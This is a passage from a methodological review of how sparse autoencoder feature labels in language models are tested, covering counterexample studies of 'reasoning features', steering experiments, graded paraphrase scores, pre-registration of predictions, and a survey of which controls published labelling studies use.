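Gemini proposed the pattern, wrote the texts and gave the verdict. The measured activations limit how much this could bias the result, since Gemini had no control over whether a passage activated the feature. But the procedure relied on Gemini to judge whether a passage contained reasoning and whether a paraphrase preserved it.

The team published examples for 20 features, and some are debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning passage, the narrator works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Many people would call both reasoning. Some paraphrases that were supposed to preserve reasoning may instead have removed it. One turned a passage in which the writer decides how to approach a question about AI ethics into a plain statement that biased training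 data is a risk. If "reasoning" means deliberating, the feature correctly did not activate on that paraphrase.

Many of the examples are clear, including the table and the cookies, so the doubtful ones don't overturn the result. Raters who could not see the activations could have removed the doubtful examples. The team could also have replaced Gemini's final verdict with a fixed rule. Gemini gave the same verdict on all 374 features. Without a case that deserved the other verdict, we can't tell whether Gemini would ever have given it.

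The researchers limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrastive selection. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. The model might also represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that no single direction can capture. The study tested the selection method, not the particular features that earlier papers named.

### Does steering rescue the label?

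Nobody who wrote the earlier papers seems to have published a reply to the counterexamples. Three of the ReasonScore authors later analysed "reasoning features" in a model that scores the steps of a solution (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026). The natural defence of the earlier claims is that amplifying the features changes how a model reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites both these steering results and the counterexamples, and the two are compatible. Amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and then check its work, even if the feature does not detect reasoning.

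Lin and colleagues amplified one feature chosen by ReasonScore and raised accuracy on 500 maths problems from 86.5% to 90.4%. When they instead amplified a random fifth of all the features, at a strength tuned on other problems, accuracy rose to 90.1%, so the gain was not specific to the reasoning feature.

They found a clearer example in features that another team had chosen for defending a model against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Of 25 features, 21 were active almost only on the first token of the undisguised request. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence against a new disguise from 51% to 91%, so an intervention can work very well through a feature whose obvious label is wrong. Steering with the four that responded to content gave no benefit.

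The Berkeley team's steering experiment adds little evidence. The team amplified three features at a single strength. Accuracy on a science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably damaged the model's output more generally.

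### Measuring how easily a label breaks

A graded score would preserve differences that a yes-or-no verdict hides. Lin and colleagues adapted the paraphrase test in this way. For each passage that activates a feature, they measured the activation $z$ on the original, on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in shuffled order, and on unrelated text. The share of activation that the paraphrase retains is

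$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

and $R_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the same share for the shuffled text. A feature's score is the median of $R_{\text{para}}$ minus the median of $R_{\text{shuffled}}$. If the activation is 10 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase, 3 on the shuffled text and 1 on unrelated text, the two shares are 0.56 and 0.22 and the difference is 0.33. A negative score means that the feature follows the words more than the meaning.

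The median score rose steadily from the token-driven features to the context-dependent ones. The features less affected by inserted words therefore tracked meaning better, although the original study reached the same conclusion about all of them that it examined.

Lin and colleagues also measured how widely a feature draws on the preceding text, without relying on a language model's judgement. They calculated how sensitive the feature's activation is to each earlier token, scaled these sensitivities into shares $p_t$ that sum to 1, and took the entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. The entropy is zero when a single token accounts for all the sensitivity. In random pairs of one context-dependent feature and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy 73% to 84% of the time. This supports the insertion test's classification, but a feature can draw on a lot of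 text without representing reasoning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beyond Token Scale* by fixing the test in advance. They looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle). They chose one feature for each kind and set its cut-off so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it. After that, a language model rewrote 100 held-out passages for each kind in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and the other kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. Blind reviewers rejected failed rewrites.

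Features from two ordinary types of SAE fired on under 5% of passages that backtracked without cue words. A feature from a new type, trained on activations averaged over a stretch of text instead of on single tokens, fired on 66%, give or take about 9 percentage points. This agrees with the Berkeley result for ordinary SAEs and shows that a single feature can do much better. The comparison somewhat favours the new SAE, because the rewriting removed words that had activated the ordinary ones, and backtracking is only one of the five kinds.

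Wang and colleagues averaged the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored across all five kinds. A feature that never fired would score 50% on this measure. The two ordinary SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three variants of a related new design did better, at 59% to 64%, but their features are still far from reliable.

Even the backtracking feature would almost certainly have failed the Berkeley test. It missed about a third of the cue-free passages, and if its activations on those passages were low enough to count as counterexamples, a search with 50 attempts would be nearly sure to find three. A feature that missed 95% of the passages would get the same result.

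A better study would combine the fixed test with a comparison group of features that have well-supported labels, such as "grief", and are matched with the reasoning features on how often they fire. The researchers would test each feature on, say, 50 cue-free and 50 cue-only passages that raters had approved without seeing any activations, and report the share of each kind that contradicts the label. They could still run an open-ended search afterwards and report how many texts it took to find each failure.

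Such a study could be small. If failure rates vary between features with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, seven features per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between average failure rates of 40% and 10%. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 63 per group. If the "grief" features failed nearly as often as the reasoning features, the problem would lie with SAE features in general or with the test. If they failed much less often, the evidence against the reasoning labels would be far stronger.

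## Pre-registered predictions in interpretability and their record in other fields

Withholding test examples ensures that the label is set before the test, but researchers can still choose the cut-off, the source of text and how to score the label after seeing the results. Pre-registration commits them to those choices in advance too, for one planned test.

### What a registration contains

*Practical Routes to Preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists by Binney, Smith and colleagues, calls for a timestamped record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace and that readers can eventually inspect. The record should state the hypotheses, measures, sampling plan, data-processing steps, and statistical tests, with the conclusions each test will support.

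Preregistrations of experiments with language models need more detail. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that also covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, a rule for handling malformed answers, and how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. These items all apply when a model writes or judges feature labels.

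Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The models seemed strongly anchored under some combinations, seemed unaffected under others, and moved away from the anchor under the rest. A researcher who reported only one combination could have claimed any of these three results. Sharing the final code would not reveal the other results, because it would not include the versions the researcher dropped.

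### A specimen for one feature

A registration for one label can be short. Suppose an interpreter has read examples of the court-citation feature's activity and settled on the label "citations of court decisions":

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Its number, the SAE and the version of the network |
| Label | "Citations of court decisions" |
| Work so far | The interpreter read 40 firing excerpts and rejected one earlier label, "legal writing" |
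| Test A: should fire | 50 random excerpts that contain a court citation |
| Test B: should stay silent | 50 random excerpts from contracts, statutes and wills, with no court citation |
| Test C: should fit the label | 50 random excerpts on which the feature fires |
| Source of text | Documents that nobody has yet run through the network |
| Judges | Two readers who see neither the activations nor each other's answers; a third settles disagreements |
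| Measure | The feature fires on an excerpt if its activation is above zero on any token |
| Pass mark | At least 40 excerpts fire in A, at most 5 fire in B, and at least 45 contain a court citation in C |
| Revision | The team reports a failure together with the label. A new label needs a new registration and new documents |
| Extra analysis | The same counts with a higher cut-off, which cannot change the verdict |

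With the numbers from the earlier example, this label would pass all three tests about 96% of the time. A feature that fires on only 70% of court citations would pass test A 8% of the time, and one that fires on 20% of other legal text would pass test B 5% of the time. If the interpreter had registered "legal writing" instead, test A would have used random legal excerpts, and only about 19 of the 50 would have activated the feature.

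A pass mark means little unless the registration also fixes the test inputs. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, counts a feature's name as verified if a second model can use it to tell ten active passages from ten inactive ones with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. That requires at least 17 correct answers out of 20. As with balanced accuracy, the label "legal writing" would easily pass if the inactive passages were random text and fail if they were all contracts and wills.

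The revision rule can allow a second attempt. Vaccaro's template permits staged designs, in which researchers state in advance which results will trigger which changes. For example, a team could allow itself one narrower label if the feature fires on 30 to 39 excerpts in test A, and reserve a second set of documents to test that label.

### A registered prediction that failed

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, registered a prediction about absorption, not about labels. They asked when an SAE will represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by one shared "fruit" direction instead of a separate feature for each member. Suppose $k$ members are active at once and the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every feature it uses. Separate features then cost $\lambda k$. A single shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$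 is the size of the part that distinguishes each member from the family. Sharing is cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Families with a low threshold should therefore show more absorption. The researchers tested this on 50 families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet, which they ran through the language model Pythia-160m. They estimated each family's threshold and measured absorption as the share of its test inputs on which the same feature was the most active. Under the registered criteria, a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two would confirm the prediction and one above −0.3 would falsify it. The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.62.

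Zhang and colleagues traced the wrong sign mainly to family size. In a family of four, any feature has a one-in-four chance of being the most active on a given member, so small families look more absorbed than large ones. The estimated threshold was also higher for small families because they had used the family's total size instead of the number of active members. Controlling for family size reduced the correlation to +0.14.

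This explanation may not be complete. Zhang and colleagues had also committed to a replication, which gave correlations of +0.12 at another site in the same model and +0.49 in a larger model. The paper attributes these results to family size too, but reports that controlling for it moved the correlations by at most 0.05, which would leave most of the +0.49 unexplained. They acknowledge that some of their checks suggest that the theory really does not carry over to trained SAEs.

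They then developed a new measure on the original 50 families. It compares how closely the SAE's directions match the family as a whole with how closely they match its individual members. After choosing one version for layer 6 and another for layer 11, they froze the analysis and applied it to families they had not yet scored:

| Measure | Original 50 families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Registered measure, layer 6 | +0.41 | not used |
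| New measure, layer 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| New measure, layer 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

The correlations barely shrank on the new families, so they were not just a result of fitting the measure to the first 50. When the researchers swapped the real members for members of other families, none of 500 random draws gave a correlation as strong. The support is still narrow because both sets of families come from WordNet and the same SAEs. Also, the version chosen for layer 6 did not clearly beat the random draws at layer 11 (p = 0.108).

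The registration lets readers see that an earlier test failed and that the researchers designed the successful measure afterwards. Without it, the paper could have presented −0.605 and −0.914 as the results of the theory's first test. Registering a test doesn't ensure that it is a good one, but a reviewer who read the plan in advance might have noticed the problem with small families.

### Registered tests in other interpretability work

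No published study appears to have registered a label for an individual feature together with test inputs and a pass mark. The closest is *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, which registered tests of the data used to score labels. One tested whether the fixed position of the strongest token in Neuronpedia's examples changes which features score best. Under the registered rule, harm meant that the scores correlated more strongly with that position than with the same features' scores on ordinary text. The correlations were 0.51 with position and 0.73 with the ordinary-text scores, so the verdict was that harm was "not shown".

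A later check with artificial rankings found that this rule starts to detect harm only when position determines about 60% of the ranking. The paper therefore warns that failing to show harm does not prove there is none. It also lists its unregistered analyses, which makes both the registered and unregistered results easier to judge.

*Before the Choice* (2026) pre-registered a plan to run further tests only if a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, beat four baselines. The probe clearly beat only one, by 2 percentage points, and did 17 points worse than a baseline that used the input text and the model's observed choice. The researchers therefore did not run the further tests.

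*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, includes a table giving the status of every analysis. One registered test found a gain of 6.4 points, below its threshold of 8.25, and is listed as unclear. Another could not be scored because its sanity check did no better than always giving the most common answer. The table labels one finding, that the model's digits could be read only at their own tokens, as exploratory. Similarly, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, reports that two of the seven results it had named in advance as falsifying did occur.

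A prediction derived from theory can still leave room for adjustment. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derived the prediction that SAEs trained on different data share "many" features, and found that 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard alternative method. This is good evidence of sharing, but "many" leaves open what percentage would have counted as a failure.

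### What a dated record can prove

Most of these records are in the researchers' own files. The table also includes two studies of language models that are not about interpretability, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026). The first used the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry.

| Study | Where the record is | Who vouches for the date |
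|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Harness Repair?* | OSF, public once the paper is posted | The registry |
| *Natural Ungrokking* | A tagged version in a code repository, released with the paper | The repository's history |
| *HiPACE* | The paper's supplement, with four dated amendments | The researchers, who cite a repository version |
| *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | A file that the author will release on publication | The author, for now |
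| *Message capacity and claim wording* | A local file with its timestamp and digital fingerprint | The researchers |

A reliable date doesn't always prove that a prediction was made blind. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), a registered engineering study, points out that its repository shows which files existed at each moment, but that readers have only the author's word that nobody had opened the results. The timing alone rules out peeking for rules that the author fixed before the data existed.

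This matters for feature labels because anyone with an SAE can check a feature on thousands of texts in minutes and register a "prediction" afterwards, and a registry would accept it. Researchers could avoid doubt about whether the prediction came first by testing on text that doesn't exist when they register. For the court-citation feature, they could register in June and test on legal documents published in July.

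### Positive results before and after registration

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

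The later trials also show that the choice of outcome matters. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, 48% to 56% of the trials could have reported a success, close to the share before 2000. Some of these benefits may be due to chance. A trial that tests a useless drug on ten independent secondary outcomes has a 22% chance of finding a significant benefit on at least one.

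In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results are known. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the 71 registered reports and 96% of the 152 ordinary papers.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate registration

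In Kaplan and Irvin's data, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the fall. They found little change in the use of placebos and argue that industry funding and selective publication would have pushed the results the other way. But the share of trials that accounted for their patients in a flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%, so other reporting standards were changing too. Approvals of new heart drugs were also falling, which may mean that researchers had fewer effective drugs to test.

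According to the start dates in Kaplan and Irvin, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the US trial registry opened. These trials were registered before publication but probably after they had started, so registration could have limited changes to the main outcome only in the later stages.

Registered reports combine pre-registration with the journal's promise to publish whatever the result. That promise alone could produce the whole gap in positive results between registered reports and ordinary papers. Suppose that 44% of all tests in psychology support their hypothesis, and that journals publish all of those but only 1 in 30 of the rest. The ordinary literature would then be 96% positive even if nobody had adjusted an analysis.

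The two formats also attract different research. Binney and colleagues found that only one of 62 registered reports in the journal *Cortex* studied people with neurological or similar conditions, compared with nearly half of the ordinary research articles. Scientists may also use registered reports to test riskier hypotheses or to replicate results they doubt.

Registration without advance review is a weaker measure, and the evidence for it is less clear. Vaccaro cites studies in which registered work has smaller effects and more null results. Binney and colleagues warn that the quality of such registrations varies widely and that a bias towards positive findings may persist. The specimen above does not include advance review, so the 52-point gap in psychology is a poor guide to what it would achieve.

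Feature labelling would allow a cleaner test of pre-registration. Researchers could randomly choose which features require a pre-registered test, and an outside group could then score all the labels on fresh text. The outcome would be the gap between the score a team claims and the score the outside group finds. If that gap varies between features with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 98 features in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the groups. The study would need several teams, since one careful team might show no gap in either group.

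### Is labelling too exploratory to register?

Interpreters rarely know in advance what a feature represents. They look at examples, try a description, notice an exception and try again. A rule that makes them commit too early could slow this process, or lead them to favour features with simple labels, such as Arabic script, over features whose meaning is harder to test.

Researchers who study data visualization have had the same argument. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) reports on a panel at which Miriah Meyer made the case against preregistration. She argued that design work changes direction as it proceeds, and that registration could do harm by imposing the values of hypothesis testing on research with other aims. Tamarinde Haven answered that a registration is "a plan, not a prison". Researchers may depart from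 it if they say so, and even in exploratory projects they can use it to record what they believed at the start.

Besançon and colleagues think registration is likely to be valuable for controlled experiments, performance benchmarks and evaluations of a technique, but they are less sure about design studies and theory. Labelling a feature involves both kinds of work. Finding the phrase "citations of court decisions" resembles design, while claiming that the feature fires on 80% of such citations is an evaluation. Only the evaluation needs to be registered, and an interpreter who makes no such claim can skip registration by presenting the label as a guess.

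The division works only if researchers keep the two steps separate in their reports. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on why different models come to represent things similarly, calls an analysis exploratory if it has no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if the researchers formulated the claim after seeing the result. It reports the results of both kinds without treating them as tests.

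Meyer's objection still has some force. If journals or readers come to trust only registered labels, interpreters will have a reason to choose features that are easy to test. Besançon and colleagues also ran into a limit of registration. They registered a plan for a language model to summarise the panel, followed it with one small change, and judged the summary "clearly insufficient" because it left out important arguments. They then wrote a fuller account by hand and kept it separate from the model's summary.

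Registration adds time to a project, but how much is hard to estimate. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that AI research should adopt registration, cites a survey in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects but recommended the practice overall. Vaccaro answers the complaint that registering is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Researchers can easily run many versions of such an experiment and report one, so registration is needed to limit a practice that expense limits elsewhere.

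Nobody could write an entry like the specimen by hand for each of a million features. A project of that size could register one procedure and apply it to every label. The registration would cover how the project draws the test texts, which model judges them, the cut-off and the pass mark. The project would then report the share of labels that pass, counting the failed labels in the total.

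## How often published labelling studies use these controls

No published review appears to have counted how often labelling studies use blinding, held-out tests, hard negatives or pre-registration. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, which grades the evidence for a feature's label. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger still if the label survives hard negatives and counterexamples and separates the feature from similar ones. These grades depend only on the test inputs, not on what the interpreter had already seen or when the researchers chose the test.

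*Position* (2026) examined a related question, whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It coded ten papers in its main audit and 30 in an extension that used only abstracts and metadata, and found no sections devoted to those assumptions. The paper notes that one person coded the main audit and its papers were deliberately selected, so it shows a gap but does not estimate how common that gap is.

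The same limit applies to the comparison below, which covers 15 studies and one tool. Researchers in that sample often fixed a label before testing it, but they seldom reported blinding, and none publicly registered the test.

### Hand labelling at a laboratory

The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect them all, so they searched for interesting ones, mostly by running a prompt through the model and looking at the features that fired most strongly. Automated labels, which the paper calls a kind of "variable name", made this much easier by showing at a glance what each feature might represent. But a researcher who finds a feature this way has read its automated label before looking at any examples.

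The team then checked some features carefully. One fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, and also on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out the label "typos", but it did fire on division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code". The team finally labelled it as a broad variety of errors in code, and warned that it might not cover all of them. Another feature fired on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not when the same name belonged to a function that multiplies. These tests use hard negatives, though the paper does not call them that. It presents the tests as case studies and does not report running them on every labelled feature.

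The team also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons much less interpretable. The paper does not mention hiding which was which, although the same laboratory had hidden this in its 2023 study. An automated comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons gave the same result, so any bias probably made little difference.

It could matter more in the team's search for missing concepts. A human rater read automated labels and decided whether each one specifically indicated a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one with the wording "especially" Feynman barely did. The result therefore depends on how a language model phrased its label as well as on what the dictionary contains.

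Experts' labels can also be too broad to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features with short labels written by an expert and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Some of this repetition may be legitimate, because the features come from several layers and two models, and a model may represent plural nouns in many places. But readers can't use a label shared by 101 features to predict where one fires and another doesn't. Testing a longer label on hard negatives taken from the other 100 features would show whether it makes such predictions possible.

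### Three small human studies

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for the three annotators whose predictions it compares with GPT-5-mini's. Each annotator summarised a feature's activating examples in at most 30 words, then predicted which of 15 unseen texts would activate it. The instructions contain no automated label, so annotators could not anchor on one.

The 30 features came from two types of SAE at five levels of sparsity, or about three for each combination. Three is far too few to compare the SAEs, but the study needed the features only to check the language model. The correlation between the scores from human and model predictions ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators, so even this check is imprecise.

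Blinding mattered more in *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), which trained SAEs on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. A physician and a medical scientist in training did a version of the intruder task, in which they tried to pick out a random token placed among four that strongly activated the same feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Source of the features | Correct answers by experts | Correct answers by a language model |
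|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 49% | 46% |
| SPINE, another type of SAE | 56% | 44% |
| Individual units of the original model | 45% | 39% |
| Random encoder | 44% | 39% |

The experts judged 100 samples from each source in the table. The standard SAE's 5-point lead over the random encoder could easily be due to chance, and SPINE's 12-point lead is at most weak evidence of a difference (p = .09). Both experts were collaborators on the project, and the paper does not report whether they knew which encoder each sample came from. As in *SAEExplainer*, they could not have favoured an encoder by judging generously, but trying slightly harder on its samples could have changed such close results.

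In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. They needed existing labels as training targets, so they first inspected 200 random features on Neuronpedia by hand. For 155 of them, the top-activating examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

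With so few coherent features, the share of accurate labels could plausibly be from 37% to 65%, and all 200 features came from one layer of one model. The paper does not say whether the inspectors read the label before looking for a pattern. If they did, they may have missed patterns in some of the 155 because the labels were misleading, just as the expert who searched for the word "missing" overlooked "citation omitted".

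Meng and colleagues then had a language model filter the remaining labels. They gave it the label and the examples together and instructed it to ignore the label when scoring how consistent the examples were. Hiding the label is a stronger control than an instruction to ignore it, and scoring consistency in a separate request without the label would have taken little extra work. They also checked 50 of the retained labels by hand and found them generally sound.

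Meng and colleagues tested the new method by having another automated judge decide whether its label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The judge's instructions count two labels as agreeing if one is a subset of the other. "Legal writing" would therefore match "court citations", so the score cannot detect an over-broad label. They acknowledge that agreement does not show that a label is correct.

### What a Neuronpedia user sees first

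Many other projects use Neuronpedia's labels. *SAEExplainer* and *SAEVerbalizer* both trained on them, and *SAGE* used Neuronpedia's method as its baseline. According to Neuronpedia's user guide, *SAE Features*, the automated label appears at the top left of a feature's page. Users can vote on it, add their own, comment, and test the feature on text they type in. Only some labels have a score.

The first substantive item on one page from 2026 is the label "visitors/guests", which is by Gemini 2.0 Flash and marked "No Scores". Below it are the settings, an empty comments section, the output tokens that the feature affects most and, at the bottom, the section for activating examples. The list of output tokens shows that the feature makes "visitors" and "guests" less likely to come next, which the label doesn't mention. A second page has the label "phrases related to website features and user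 engagement", which a bot requested from GPT-4o-mini. That page also has no comments.

A label can influence a researcher even before they open a feature's page. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other directions, including by similarity to the text of their labels. Someone who searches for "deception" will find features that a language model described in those terms, and may miss a feature that matches better but has a poor label. Neuronpedia explains that labels added by users may also be included in data exports for researchers. A researcher could then mistake a label for an independent human judgement when the person who wrote it had the machine's label on the screen.

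Neuronpedia also has a labelling method modelled on the automated labels in Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Its listed settings give the labelling model 24 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, the token where the feature activates most strongly, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. They include no text on which the feature is inactive.

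Existing software can already hide the label. Someone embedding a feature in another web page can set separately whether to show the label, the activations and the box for testing text. A team could use these settings to build a rating page that shows everything except the label, but it would also have to hide the web address, which includes the names of the model and the dictionary.

### The controls in 15 studies and one tool

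The table covers 16 cases from 2023 to 2026, most of them from the last two years. The sample is not random and does not provide an estimate for the field. It includes studies known for using one of the controls, along with laboratory work, small human studies and Neuronpedia, so it probably makes the controls look more common than they are.

"Yes" means that the researchers describe using the control, and "part" means that they used it for only some features or labels. "No" means that their description shows they did not use it, and "n.r." means that they do not report whether they did. A dash means that the control does not apply, for instance because the study had no human raters.

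| Study or tool | Origin hidden from raters | Automated label hidden at first | Label fixed before testing | Hard negatives | Counterexample search | Public registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | yes | n.r. | part | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Gated SAEs), 2024 | yes | n.r. | no | no | n.r. | n.r. |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | n.r. | no | part | part | part | n.r. |
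| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | n.r. | – | – | no | – | n.r. |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | n.r. | – | yes | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | n.r. |
| Han and colleagues (*SAGE*), 2025 | – | – | yes | part | yes | n.r. |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (InterpAgent), 2026 | – | – | n.r. | yes | yes | n.r. |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
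| *SAEExplainer*, 2026 | yes | – | yes | yes | n.r. | n.r. |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | n.r. | yes | yes | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Meng and colleagues, 2026 | n.r. | n.r. | no | no | n.r. | n.r. |
| Delisle and Tan, 2026 | – | – | yes | yes | n.r. | n.r. |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | n.r. |
| Zhang and colleagues (*HiPACE*), 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | part |
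| Neuronpedia | no | no | part | n.r. | part | n.r. |

Ten of the 16 studies fixed at least some labels before testing them. In eight studies, raters could have favoured one source over another, and three of these report hiding the source from them. *HiPACE* is the only study with a dated plan, but the plan was in the paper's own supplement and concerned absorption rather than labels.

Studies rarely combine controls on the judge with controls on the test inputs. Four of the five studies with a full "yes" for hard negatives used language models and activation measurements as judges instead of people. The studies with careful human ratings mostly showed people examples that activate the feature, random intruders or a label to assess. In this sample, only *SAEExplainer* reports both hiding the source from human raters and testing them on closely matched texts.

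### Not reported is not the same as not done

Jin and colleagues do not report whether their annotators knew which SAE a feature came from, so the entry is "n.r." The printed instruction sheet doesn't name the SAE, so an annotator who saw only the sheet would have been blind. Wu and colleagues mark where they reduced or omitted human ratings for lack of time. They may also have mixed the samples from different encoders, but a reader cannot tell.

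This problem affects human evaluation well beyond interpretability. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) analyses how language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025 document their human evaluations. It acknowledges that extra documentation takes effort, but recommends that researchers report their compromises openly. For a feature study, one sentence on what the raters could see would provide most of the information needed for the first two columns.

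A "yes" also relies on the researchers' own account of what they did. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, running the code as well as reading the text, and found 51 problems that human reviewers had overlooked. A similar check of labelling studies could confirm from the code whether the test examples were separate from those used to write the labels, but it could show what raters saw on screen only if the team had kept the rating page.

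### Why researchers leave the controls out

Human time is the reason researchers give most directly. Wu and colleagues cite the cost of expert annotation and the shortage of licensed physicians, and use a language model to judge the rest of their features. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 12 minutes per feature, roughly the pace in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one person would need about 150 years of full-time work to label them all.

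The time labelling takes explains why people don't label whole dictionaries, but not why they omit controls from the samples they do label. A team could estimate the share of accurate labels to within 5 percentage points by checking 385 at random, which would take about 77 hours at 12 minutes each. Once the team has recruited raters, shuffling the features and hiding their source takes almost no extra work, though adding hard negatives and pre-registering the study takes more.

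Some researchers avoid the cost by not asking people to label features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use images that people have already annotated with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, a program finds the features whose activity best matches the annotations. It then checks whether those features respond correctly to pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. The annotators never saw the features, so expectations about them could not have influenced the annotations.

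Searching thousands of features for the best match will still produce some good matches by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search:

$$\Delta\text{MatchScore} = \text{MatchScore}_{\text{trained}} - \text{MatchScore}_{\text{untrained}}$$

The method works only for concepts that someone has already annotated, so it can't describe a feature that represents anything else.

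Technical difficulty is another reason studies omit these controls. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label, because such text is hard to generate without bias. They left the problem to future work. Tian and colleagues later avoided part of it by generating text from a feature's examples instead of its label.

Researchers may also see little need to test a label they regard as provisional, because a "variable name" only has to help someone find a feature again and testing every name would waste effort. But a label is no longer provisional once other projects reuse it. Meng and colleagues used 48,000 of Neuronpedia's labels in each of their largest training sets, and also used Neuronpedia's labels as the reference answers in their main test. They sensibly filtered labels in response to the errors they had found, but the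 filter relied on top-activating examples, which cannot show that a label is too broad.

### Calls for auditing, and the objections

Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as the third step in working out what a network does, after dividing it into parts and describing what each part does. They say that if a description fails its test, researchers must improve either the description or the division. A failed label can therefore mean that the SAE has split or merged concepts badly, which rewording the label won't fix.

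*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for checking such work. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. The dispute was not about SAE labels, and blinding raters might not have prevented it, but it shows that peer reviewers can approve two incompatible accounts when researchers have not agreed on a test.

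Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time after publication. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines, which the community could keep revising. Their initial list already covers several controls that matter for labels:

| Problem | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| An explanation that fails on broader data | Held-out data and counterfactual inputs |
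| Hand-picked examples | Random or complete samples, with negative cases reported |
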